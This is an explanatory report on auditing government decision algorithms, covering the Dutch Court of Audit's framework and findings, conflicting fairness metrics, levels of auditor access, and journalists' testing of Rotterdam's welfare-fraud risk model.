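# Auditing government algorithms: in-depth audits, cryptographic verification and black-box testing compared

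## What is an audit of a government algorithm?

Governments use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, how to assign school places and whom to investigate for fraud. An audit of such a system is a methodical check of how it works and how it affects people. People use the term loosely. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators, applies it to everything from a review of an organisation's paperwork to a line-by-line reading of its source code. Many agencies audit themselves, but outside checks matter because an agency usually knows far more about its own system than the courts, parliaments and citizens it answers to.

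Someone outside a government agency can check its algorithm in three main ways. An in-depth audit gives the auditor access to some or all of the code, data, documents and staff. In black-box testing, the auditor judges the system by its inputs, its outputs and what happens afterwards. Cryptographic verification uses a mathematical proof that a computer did what the agency says it did, without revealing the secret parts of the computation.

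### The parts of a decision system

A hypothetical city pays welfare benefits to 2,000 people and has enough investigators to examine 450 of them a year. It wants to pick the 450 whose claims are most likely to contain errors.

The city starts with its old case files, which serve as training data. Each describes a person (age, rent, household, missed appointments) and records whether an investigator found something wrong. A learning program searches the files for patterns that go with a finding of error and produces the trained model, a formula whose numbers, the parameters, come from the data. The model turns each current claimant's details into a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags everyone above a threshold that officials set. Ordinary code around the model applies rules that people wrote by hand, such as exempting anyone the city checked last year. An investigator then opens the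 file, asks for bank statements, perhaps calls the person in, and records an outcome. That record may be used to train next year's model. Rotterdam and Amsterdam have both built risk-scoring models of roughly this kind.

Problems can enter at any of these points, and some are easy to overlook. For example, the training data contain what officials wrote down, which may differ from what claimants did. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare model in a Latin American country. Every month the system suggested alerts for children in the top five per cent of estimated risk. Users were told that the score measured a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted a specific administrative intervention. At the five per cent threshold, it missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities separated. It also gave high scores to foreign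 children less often than to citizens. Many migrant children in the country have no national identification number, so they are probably underrepresented in the data.

People and procedures shape the result as much as the model does. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the job-matching service of Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The audit used about 497,000 records and divided the process into seven stages. Only two belonged to the platform, so an audit of the software alone would have missed most of the process. Staff kept no record of why they chose their search keywords, and nobody stored the profiles that a search left out. Men and women fared about equally overall, but in vacancies with mid-range salaries women reached the shortlist at 79 per cent of the men's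 rate. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the platform matched people to jobs, so they could not tell how much it contributed to that gap.

### What kinds of system governments run

How much an auditor can learn by reading a system depends on the kind of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what officials, citizens and auditors can do with them.

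The simplest government algorithms consist of rules that people wrote. Florida, Texas and California have run benefit eligibility platforms of this type, and their failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a Dutch example, Avola, a rule engine that encodes the written law on welfare eligibility. It supports caseworkers, who still make their own determinations. An auditor can compare such rules with the statute, but this is harder when thousands of rules interact, and reading a rule correctly is not enough to establish its effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which may disadvantage women on maternity leave although it mentions neither sex nor children.

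The next type is a statistical model that an expert can still read. A Pennsylvania county uses one, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a family a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An auditor can read the list of weights to see what raises a score.

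With opaque models this stops working. A random forest combines the answers of a great many decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic with no obvious meaning. An auditor may hold the complete file and still be unable to say why it flagged a given person, so the audit has to proceed by experiment. (Rystrøm and colleagues call these "black-box systems". Black-box testing is a different matter: a journalist may have to use it on a very simple rule, if the agency will not show the rule.)

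General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, pose a further obstacle to audits because an outside company usually trained the model. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A city in that position may be unable to show an auditor the training data, even if it opens all its own files. Some governments now use these models to build agents, which act across several databases over many steps. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot in this direction. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that monitoring agents while they run has to replace checking them afterwards.

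### What an auditor may want to know

One question in an audit is whether the system is lawful. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the Dutch government's SyRI system, which was used to look for possible welfare fraud, breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Better predictions would not obviously have made the system lawful.

An auditor can separately measure accuracy, meaning how many of the people the system flags turn out to have errors in their claims, and how many people with such errors it misses. An auditor may also check whether the agency applied the rule it announced, and whether that rule was fixed in advance and the same for everyone. Computer scientists call this property procedural regularity, and a system can have it even if its rule is bad.

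Public auditors tend to ask more broadly whether the agency has the system under control. The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's independent auditor of public spending and administration, built a framework for this in 2021. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by its staff members van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, describes the framework. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and sets norms for governance, privacy, model and data, and general IT controls, such as who can log in and make changes.

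Audit findings can become outdated. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that agencies and firms often retrain models on new data, sometimes weekly or daily, and that earlier test results may not hold for the new version.

And then there is fairness, where the trouble starts with the definition.

### Error rates and rival definitions of fairness

Suppose the invented city's 2,000 claimants fall into two groups of equal size, and suppose that we somehow know the truth about every claim.

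| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With errors in their claims | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 60 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 90 | 180 |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags ÷ all flags) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags ÷ people without errors) | 10% | 22.5% |
| Miss rate (unflagged errors ÷ all errors) | 40% | 40% |

The city can truthfully say that its model treats the two groups alike, because four in ten flagged cases in each group contain an error and the model misses the same share of errors in both. But among people who did nothing wrong, those in group B are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in group A.

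Better programming cannot simply remove this conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that ties the measures together. If *p* is the share of a group with errors (its base rate), then, in the terms of the table:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − miss rate)

FDR is the false discovery rate. The first factor is the ratio of people with errors to people without, which is 1/9 in group A and 1/4 in group B. The second is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, which is 1.5 in both groups. The third is the share of errors that the model catches, which is 0.6 in both. The product is 0.10 for group A and 0.225 for group B. Since the last two factors are equal, the whole difference comes from how common errors are in each group.

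The city could try to lower group B's false positive rate to 10 per cent, which allows 80 wrong flags. To keep flags equally likely to be correct in both groups, the model could then make only about 53 correct flags in group B, and it would miss 73 per cent of that group's errors instead of 40. Alternatively, the city could find a way to keep all 120 correct flags and cut the wrong ones to 80. Flags would then be correct 60 per cent of the time in group B and 40 per cent in group A, so investigators would have good reason to treat flags from the two groups differently. A further definition of fairness, statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. The current system flags 15 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B.

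These measures became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both could be right. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ that much, ratings that are equally reliable for both groups must have different error rates.

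Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with no threshold. They set three conditions. Each score must match the actual probability in each group, so that a score of 0.3, for example, means a 30 per cent chance of the predicted outcome. People who have that outcome must get the same average score in each group, and so must people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so a city that replaced its model with human judgement would face the same conflict.

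An auditor therefore has to make an ethical and legal argument for which measure matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Officials may see a welfare investigation as a second look, but a claimant whose payments stop in the meantime will experience it as something closer to a penalty. Philosophers also disagree about the measures, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness at all.

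The example also assumed knowledge that real auditors seldom have. An auditor can calculate a false discovery rate from the results of investigations, but a false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people who weren't investigated had clean claims. To estimate that, the city would have to check a random sample. The base rates are also unreliable. If investigators have searched group B harder in the past, some of the gap between 100 and 200 may come from the extra searching.

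### Three instruments and a scale of access

In an in-depth audit, the auditor works inside the audited body, including any contractor that builds or runs the system for it. The UK's National Audit Office has published a catalogue for such audits, written with the audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands. It covers governance, data quality, model development, testing before launch, later changes and live operation.

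Black-box testing needs less cooperation, and sometimes none. A tester may submit made-up applications that differ in one detail, or compare past decisions with what later happened, as ProPublica did. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum notes that such tests can show a problem in the outputs but generally do not reveal its cause.

Cryptographic verification has a narrower aim, to check whether an agency followed its own rule. The agency publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its secret rule in advance, and later supplies a zero-knowledge proof that this rule produced a given decision. In a related technique, remote attestation, secure hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes remote attestation for public grants, but acknowledges that it does not by itself satisfy a duty not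 to discriminate.

How far each instrument reaches into an agency is a matter of degree. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, replaced the usual pair of "white-box" and "black-box" with seven levels of access. Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards algorithm auditing*, spell them out:

| Level | What the auditor has | What this makes possible |
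|---|---|---|
| 7. White-box | Everything, including the type and structure of the model | Questioning the choice of model itself |
| 6. Learning goal | Level 5, plus the objective that training pursued | Retraining the model and weighing bias against performance |
| 5. Parameter control | Level 4, plus the power to change the model's parameters | Testing how stable the results are |
| 4. Outcome access | Level 3, plus the true outcomes | Comparing error rates between groups |
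| 3. Input access | The model's answers on the real training inputs | Comparing how often the model flags each group |
| 2. Model access | The model's answers to invented cases | Probing for odd or unequal treatment |
| 1. Process access | No contact with the model, only checklists and guidelines | Checking that procedures exist |

The OECD article used "black-box" for the lowest level, while Koshiyama and colleagues use it for level 2. The higher the level, the more the audited body discloses and the more detailed the auditor's findings are.

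Black-box testing covers levels 2 to 4, though testers who have only a file of past decisions cannot put new cases to the model. The form of the output also matters. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes between auditors who see only a yes or no, those who see the score, and those who see the raw number behind the score. In the invented city, auditors who see only a yes or no would know that the system flagged a claimant, while those who see the score would also know whether she had barely crossed the threshold.

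In-depth audits approach level 7, but they also use evidence that the scale hardly measures, such as interviews, internal memos and the history of how the agency came to build the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access, and concludes that it and white-box access allow far more scrutiny than querying the model alone. Cryptographic verification does not fit naturally into the table, because a citizen who checks a proof may see neither the model nor the data, which is less than an auditor at level 2 would see. The citizen can still be more certain than that auditor that the agency applied the rule it had committed to.

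## How do public audit offices carry out in-depth audits?

Most countries have an independent public auditor, known as a supreme audit institution, and some of these now audit algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit is useful to study because it publishes its questions and marking scheme as well as its results. It applied its 2021 framework to nine government systems in 2022 and has since made such audits part of its yearly work.

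### The questions in the Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit started by asking ministries for the algorithms they used to make predictions or recommend actions. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) counts 86, about a third of which made decisions automatically. Almost no ministry had a complete list. The Court knew of no existing tool for auditing algorithms, so it built one from laws, guidelines and established standards, and tested it on three systems.

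The framework lists risks and attaches a question to each. The governance questions are about how the agency manages the algorithm. Has the agency written down what the algorithm is for and who is responsible for it? Does it have a written agreement with any outside supplier? Does anyone regularly check that the algorithm still does its job?

The questions on model and data are the most technical. Auditors ask, for example, whether the developers kept the training data separate from the test data, since testing a model on cases it has already learned from overstates its performance. They ask about "target leakage", which happens when the training data contain information that the agency would only have after the event it wants to predict. They also ask how the agency makes sure that everyone who goes into the system comes out of it, and whether it has checked the model and data for bias.

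The privacy questions mostly follow European data protection law. An agency may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks and how it will limit them, and it must not collect more data than it needs. Finally, auditors check the general IT controls that apply to any computer system. They check who can log in, whether the agency withdraws access when someone changes jobs, whether a log records every change, and whether there are backups. Without these controls, someone could edit a pension system's code unnoticed and change who gets paid.

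Ethics is officially a fifth perspective, but it has no questions of its own. The Court links four ethical principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency) to questions in the other groups.

### From a single control to an opinion on the minister

A control is any measure that limits a risk, such as a monthly check of who has access. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe the four steps the Court takes to get from individual controls to a verdict.

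1. The auditors rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective.
2. They rate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains despite the controls, as low, medium or high. If a control is ineffective, the residual risk starts at high. The auditors may lower it if the context or some other measure makes up for the weakness.
3. They conclude whether the agency's use of the algorithm meets the framework.
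4. If it does not, they decide whether to record a "consideration" or a "shortcoming" against the responsible minister.

*Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Dutch Court of Audit's full report on the nine systems, describes the first step in more detail. The audited body explains how it limits each risk and hands over documents to prove it. The auditors also interview staff and note what they observe. At least two auditors make the first assessment and send it to the audited body, which can respond and supply more documents. They then rate the controls again, and the whole team compares the ratings across all the systems to keep them consistent.

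A high residual risk on one important element is enough for a system to fail an audit. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, failed its audit in 2022 mainly because of its IT controls. It could not properly show that access to the algorithm and its data was limited to staff who needed it. The verdict does not mean that the Bank calculated anyone's pension wrongly.

### Nine systems in 2022

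The Court chose systems that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be misusing. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and technologies.

| Agency | What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Passed |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Data exchange | Passed |
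| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Data exchange | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for COVID-19 business support | Risk classification | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses applications for rent allowance | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
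| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Learning model | Failed on several counts |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Search function | Failed on several counts |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | Image recognition | Failed on several counts |

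The Court deliberately picked risky systems, so the failure rate of six in nine can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. It also considered only systems then in use, which excluded the best-known Dutch case, a model that the benefits department used until July 2020 to select applications for manual checks. The data protection authority had found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

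All three systems that passed were technically simple, but four other simple systems failed. One that passed is used by the Central Judicial Collection Agency to look up a vehicle's owner in the vehicle register by number plate. The agency has a written agreement with the register's keeper about the quality of the service, and it regularly monitors performance and disruptions.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that six of the nine bodies did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This was the most common fault, and the Court had been reporting similar weaknesses in government IT for years.

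The National Office for Identity Data had hired an outside company to develop and run the software that checks passport photos, but the contract contained no clear terms about the algorithm. The Office could not verify that the software judged photos correctly, and it did not know which features of a photo the software used. It also had no way of noticing if the software rejected photos of people from some backgrounds more often than others.

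The police system learned from past crime records to predict where incidents would occur. If officers had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily, they would have recorded more crime there, and the forecasts could have led them back. The police had not checked for this. They had also collected nationality data that the calculations did not use, and had not carried out a privacy assessment.

The Court found that most of the agencies had never checked their systems for bias. It did not find that any of the nine systems was biased, but concluded that it could not rule bias out. It also examined which variables the systems used. Six used no variables that would encourage discrimination, such as nationality. The law required two others to use such information, because a state pension depends on years spent living or working in the Netherlands, and rent allowance depends on nationality or a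 residence permit. The ninth was the passport-photo system.

Finding no sensitive characteristics among a model's variables gives auditors only limited reassurance, as an example in *Algoritmes getoetst* shows. Suppose investigators used to concentrate on people who secretly lived with a partner while claiming benefits as single. A model trained on their files will be good at finding that kind of fraud. If mostly women commit it, the model will select women for investigation more often, even if sex is not one of its variables, and investigators will find more violations among women.

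The audit has a similar gap on accuracy. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used its experience to improve its model for business support, but it had not analysed how its awards differed from what businesses applied for, so the Court could not tell whether the agency was refusing the right applications. The chart summarising the results covers twelve elements, including access, backups, privacy policy and bias, but none measures how often an algorithm gets the answer right.

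### What the later audits found

Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen report that, in the yearly audits that followed, weak governance tended to accompany other weaknesses. For example, an agency that did not monitor an algorithm's performance often had no evidence that it had dealt with the risks in the model either. Developers frequently worked apart from lawyers, managers and the people who would use the system. There was also no standard way to deal with bias, which makes it harder for an auditor to say that an agency has done too little.

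The Netherlands Court of Audit also surveyed AI use across government for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), in which 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The Court warned that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it is much shallower than the audits of single systems.

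The latest results came out in May 2026. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the yearly report on the justice ministry, includes an audit of a police system called iTrechter. The system searches data from sensors, such as number-plate cameras, for patterns that the police associate with crime, called profiles. When a vehicle fits a profile, the system produces a hit, and officers decide whether to act on it. A hit alone does not entitle them to use their police powers. The audit covered a team that works on main transport routes such as motorways.

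The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for longer than a year. But the police had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. The software was so old that it could break down beyond repair, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

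The Court then gave more specific answers to questions from members of parliament, published in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. For about half the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly stated why they needed the personal data involved. They had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group. The Court had not tested the sensors, so the audit does not show how often a camera misreads a plate.

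Above all, the police lacked data on outcomes. The motorway team did not track how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those follow-ups turned up anything, so nobody could calculate the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong. A system can therefore do fairly well on a list of 48 risks even though the public cannot tell whether it works.

The Court addressed that question directly in a second audit. Dutch customs uses thousands of risk profiles to decide which shipments to inspect, and hundreds concern strategic goods, such as weapons and products with both civilian and military uses. The profiles are fairly simple rules that staff write by hand, and they do not learn from data. The Court examined a few of them as part of a wider study of export controls and published the findings in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie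 van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026).

Some of the profiles had produced one hit or none in all of 2024. Another had the wrong settings, which caused all but one of its hits, and the remaining hit led to nothing. One profile had 31 hits, and customs told the auditors that some were justified. Customs had a procedure for evaluating profiles against what inspectors found, but in the evaluations the Court saw, staff had mainly counted hits and inspections. The Court concluded that customs could not show how effective the profiles were, although they are its main tool for choosing what to inspect.

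Other Dutch overseers sometimes check first whether an algorithm predicts accurately, which a review of policies and access logs may not reveal. In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported on OxRec, an algorithm that probation services use about 44,000 times a year when they advise judges and prosecutors. The Inspectorate concluded that OxRec had never predicted reoffending accurately, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

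### The shared audit catalogue

The Court also helped write the audit catalogue that the UK's National Audit Office publishes. It first came out in 2020, and the audit offices updated it in 2023. The catalogue lists risks and possible tests for auditors. It covers machine learning, whereas most of the algorithms the Court has audited are simpler.

Some of those tests need only paperwork and interviews, but others require the model and the data so that auditors can rerun the model or try to reproduce it. The Dutch framework asks about the same technical subjects, but the Court usually answers its questions by looking at what the agency has done. On bias, for instance, it looks for evidence that the agency ran a check, whereas an auditor with the data could run one. Norway's audit office, which co-wrote the catalogue, later published an audit of AI across Norway's central government in 2024.

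### Reading documents, reading code and running the model

In 2021 the Court declared that algorithms were "not a black box" for an independent auditor, since it had been able to examine every algorithm it identified. Even if that is right, what an audit with full access can establish depends a good deal on how the auditors use that access.

Suppose the invented city from earlier says that its model misses 40 per cent of the claims with errors. An auditor could check this in several ways.

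| What the auditor does | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the city's test report | The city ran a test and recorded a miss rate of 40 per cent | Whether the test was sound |
| Reads the code | The program calculates the miss rate correctly and applies the stated threshold | What the model does with real claims |
| Runs the trained model on stored cases | The model does miss 40 per cent of the errors in those cases | Whether the records are right, and how the model treats other cases |
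| Trains the model again from the same data | The data and code that the city handed over do produce this model | Whether the data were suitable in the first place |

The Dutch method belongs mostly in the first row. The auditors saw the models in 2022 and could explain in outline how they worked, but based their ratings on documents and interviews. The published description of the method does not mention running a model on data.

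Auditors have good reason to start with documents. Testing would not have revealed that six agencies did not know who had access to their systems, or that the contract for the passport-photo software left out the essentials. But documents show only what an agency wrote down, so an agency with a poor model may do better in such an audit than one with a good model if its files are tidier.

Reading the code brings auditors closer to the system, but it can still mislead them. The wrong settings in the customs profile, for example, may lie outside the code. The problem is greater with machine learning, because the code that people wrote mainly describes how to train and apply the model. The rule that decides whether a claimant gets a high score is in the model's parameters, which can number in the thousands or millions.

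Running the model shows what it does with the details the auditor enters, but not necessarily what it would do with anyone else's. If a system bases its decisions on 20 yes-or-no facts about a claimant, there are about a million possible combinations, and a computer can test them all. With 60 facts there are more than a billion billion, and testing them at a rate of a million per second would take over 36,000 years.

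Auditors can also have less access than it seems. The Court could not find out which variables the passport-photo software used, because the agency it was auditing did not know either. By 2022 the Court was making the more careful claim that algorithms were "often" not a black box for auditors.

### What no general procedure can decide

Auditors cannot replace all this testing with a tool that analyses any program and reports with certainty how it will behave, because such a tool is mathematically impossible. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article on holding automated decisions to account, discusses why.

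A perfect checker would be a program that reads the text of any other program and correctly reports whether that program will ever refuse an applicant. Given any program P, such as one that searches for a number with some rare property, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, refuses an applicant. Because the new program refuses someone only if P finishes, we could learn from the checker's report on it whether P finishes or runs for ever.

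Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can predict, for every program P, whether P finishes or runs for ever. Suppose such a predictor existed. Someone could then write a program that gives its own text to the predictor and does the opposite of the result, looping for ever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". Either way the prediction is wrong, so the predictor cannot exist, and neither can the perfect checker. A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to every property of what programs compute, except trivial properties that all programs have or that none do.

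The theorem rules out a single method that works on every possible program, but auditors may still be able to check a particular benefit system. Most government systems are much simpler than the programs in the proof. A decision tree, for example, checks a limited number of conditions and then stops. With the 20 yes-or-no facts above, an auditor can try every case.

Even the system with 60 facts may be easy to check for a particular property. If the program uses a claimant's nationality only to choose the language of a letter, an auditor can see from the code, without testing any cases, that nationality does not directly affect the decision. In a logistic regression, where each fact has a fixed weight, a positive weight on missed appointments means one more missed appointment always raises the score if everything else stays the same.

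Automatic tools can help with larger programs as long as they can answer "don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". Such a tool does not contradict Turing's result, and it may be very useful if "don't know" is rare. The auditor can then examine the remaining cases by hand or ask the agency to rewrite the code that the tool could not decide.

Such proofs cover the program, but many of an auditor's questions also depend on facts outside it. To determine whether the invented city wrongly flags more people in one group than in another, an auditor needs to know who the claimants are and which of them made errors, which the code doesn't show.

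Kroll and colleagues argue that agencies should consider how a system will be checked when they design it, rather than when an auditor arrives. It is much easier to prove that a program has a certain property if its developers knew that someone would need to prove it.

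## What does access to a model and its data reveal?

The Netherlands Court of Audit judged models mainly by documents and interviews. Journalists, who have no right to inspect anything, have twice tested models directly. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, examined systems that Rotterdam and Amsterdam built to find errors and fraud in welfare claims. In Rotterdam it could run the model but did not know whom investigators had found at fault. In Amsterdam it also learned what investigators had found, but only as totals the city had calculated.

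### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them by risk with a machine-learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Officials treated the top tenth as high risk and selected about 1,000 people a year on average for checks. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes, and small errors led to cuts in benefits or demands for repayment.

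The journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across Europe. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. It also released a list of variables, its performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. But these materials did not include the trained model, which was needed to calculate a score.

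It took another year to get the model. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the team's own account, describes the dispute. The city argued that fraudsters could use the model to avoid detection. The journalists replied that most of the variables were hard or impossible to change, and that the most influential one was age. The city agreed at one point to create artificial data so they could train a similar model, and at another to let them test the real data in its basement on a computer with no network connection, but it backed out both times. In September 2022 the case reached an independent appeals committee, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model. Days later the city agreed to give it to the journalists.

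Rotterdam still refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons, and sent charts of each variable instead. The file with the charts mistakenly included the records behind them, which covered 12,707 people but contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The journalists consulted privacy experts and lawyers, and decided to keep the data until they had published. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture of the system only six years after its launch, when the city had already stopped using it.

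### What the files showed

Rotterdam's model is a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees. In each tree, the answers to up to nine questions about a person lead to a value. Each new tree is trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, and the model combines all 500 values into a score between 0 and 1. The model's 315 input variables include age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers. Reading the trees doesn't reveal how much being a woman affects the score, because later questions in a tree may differ for men and women.

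Some faults were visible before anyone ran the model. Caseworkers could write comments about a claimant, but the system recorded only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story the journalists wrote with WIRED, adds that the caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes fed into the model. Another variable gave each language a number, but about half the people had a 0, and the city did not know what 0 meant.

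The training data were also a poor match for the city's welfare population. A representative sample would have included about 880 people under 27, but the data included only 52. Age influenced the score more than any other factor, yet the model's high scores for young people were based on these few examples. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent of those the city investigated at random. The records also did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes.

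The city had found many of its training cases through anonymous tips and themed checks, such as checks of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports notes that if these methods selected men and women differently, the model could have learned a difference in rule-breaking that did not exist.

The code included a script to check whether the system flagged people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status too often. Rotterdam confirmed it had never used the script, but said it had run similar tests. An auditor with only the code could easily have assumed that the city used the script routinely.

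Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 per cent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evaluation for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50 per cent figure is right. If random checks find violations in 21 per cent of people, a model that does 50 per cent better would find them in nearly a third of the people it flags. The city would gain something, but more than two-thirds of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

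### Comparing groups and changing one trait

Once they had the model and the data, the journalists could test all 315 variables in two ways. In both tests, they counted a person as flagged if the score was high enough to fall in the top tenth of scores in the training data, which was how Rotterdam defined high risk.

In the first test, the journalists scored everyone in the training data and compared how often the model flagged different groups, such as women and men. This shows which groups the model flags more often, but not why. Women could score higher just because the women in the data happened to be younger.

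For the second test, the auditors made two copies of the whole dataset. They set everyone's sex to male in one and to female in the other, left every other variable alone, and scored both. This compared each person only with himself or herself, so any difference in the score had to come from the change in sex.

| Trait | Comparing real groups | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged as someone who has | More than 1.5 times as likely as someone who passed 720 days earlier |
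| Is a parent | Flagged at almost 1.7 times the average rate | With one child, flagged at 1.09 times the average rate |
| Is a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than for men | Average score almost 0.02 higher, and 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Is young | Younger people score higher | Age alone moves the average score between 0.45 and 0.559 |

The two columns can differ a lot. Most of the effect of being a parent disappears in the second test, so it must come largely from things that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The effect of being a woman grows in the second test. Being female in itself raised a person's score, but other differences between the men and women in the data partly hid this. The journalists repeated both tests on artificial data that resembled the real records. There, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, so comparing groups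 alone would have suggested a bias against men, even though changing only a person's sex to female clearly raised the score.

Changing one trait can create people who could not exist, such as a parent with no children. The journalists found more than 130 links like this between variables and changed the linked variables together, but some unlikely combinations remained, such as being over 60 with a young child.

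The method also can't test a trait that the model does not use. Ethnicity was not among Rotterdam's variables, so the journalists could not switch it. The nearest substitute was language, which about 20 variables measured in some way. When the journalists set all the variables on Dutch proficiency to "poor" instead of "strong", people became 2.22 times as likely to be flagged. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin.

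No one could test every combination of 315 variables, so the journalists built a few profiles based on the single-trait results and on interviews with people whom the city had investigated. In one, a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where 30,000 is the highest risk. Changing the man to a woman adds 4,542 places, two children add 2,134, a long relationship that has ended adds 3,267, and trouble paying the bills adds 1,959. The resulting rank is about 28,700, which is in the top tenth, starting at 27,000. These ranks are approximate because the city did not release the full ranking, so the journalists simulated it from the average and spread of the real scores. In another comparison, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

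### What was missing without outcomes

These results show who was flagged but not whether the flags were right. A model meant to detect rule-breaking should give higher scores to groups that break the rules more often. In the invented city, the model flagged group B twice as often as group A, but its flags were equally reliable for both. The journalists could not tell whether the flags from Rotterdam's model were also equally reliable across groups, because the city refused, on privacy grounds, to share the investigators' findings on the people in the training data. Without outcome data by group, nobody outside the city could say whether the flags were more often wrong for women, parents or people with poor Dutch.

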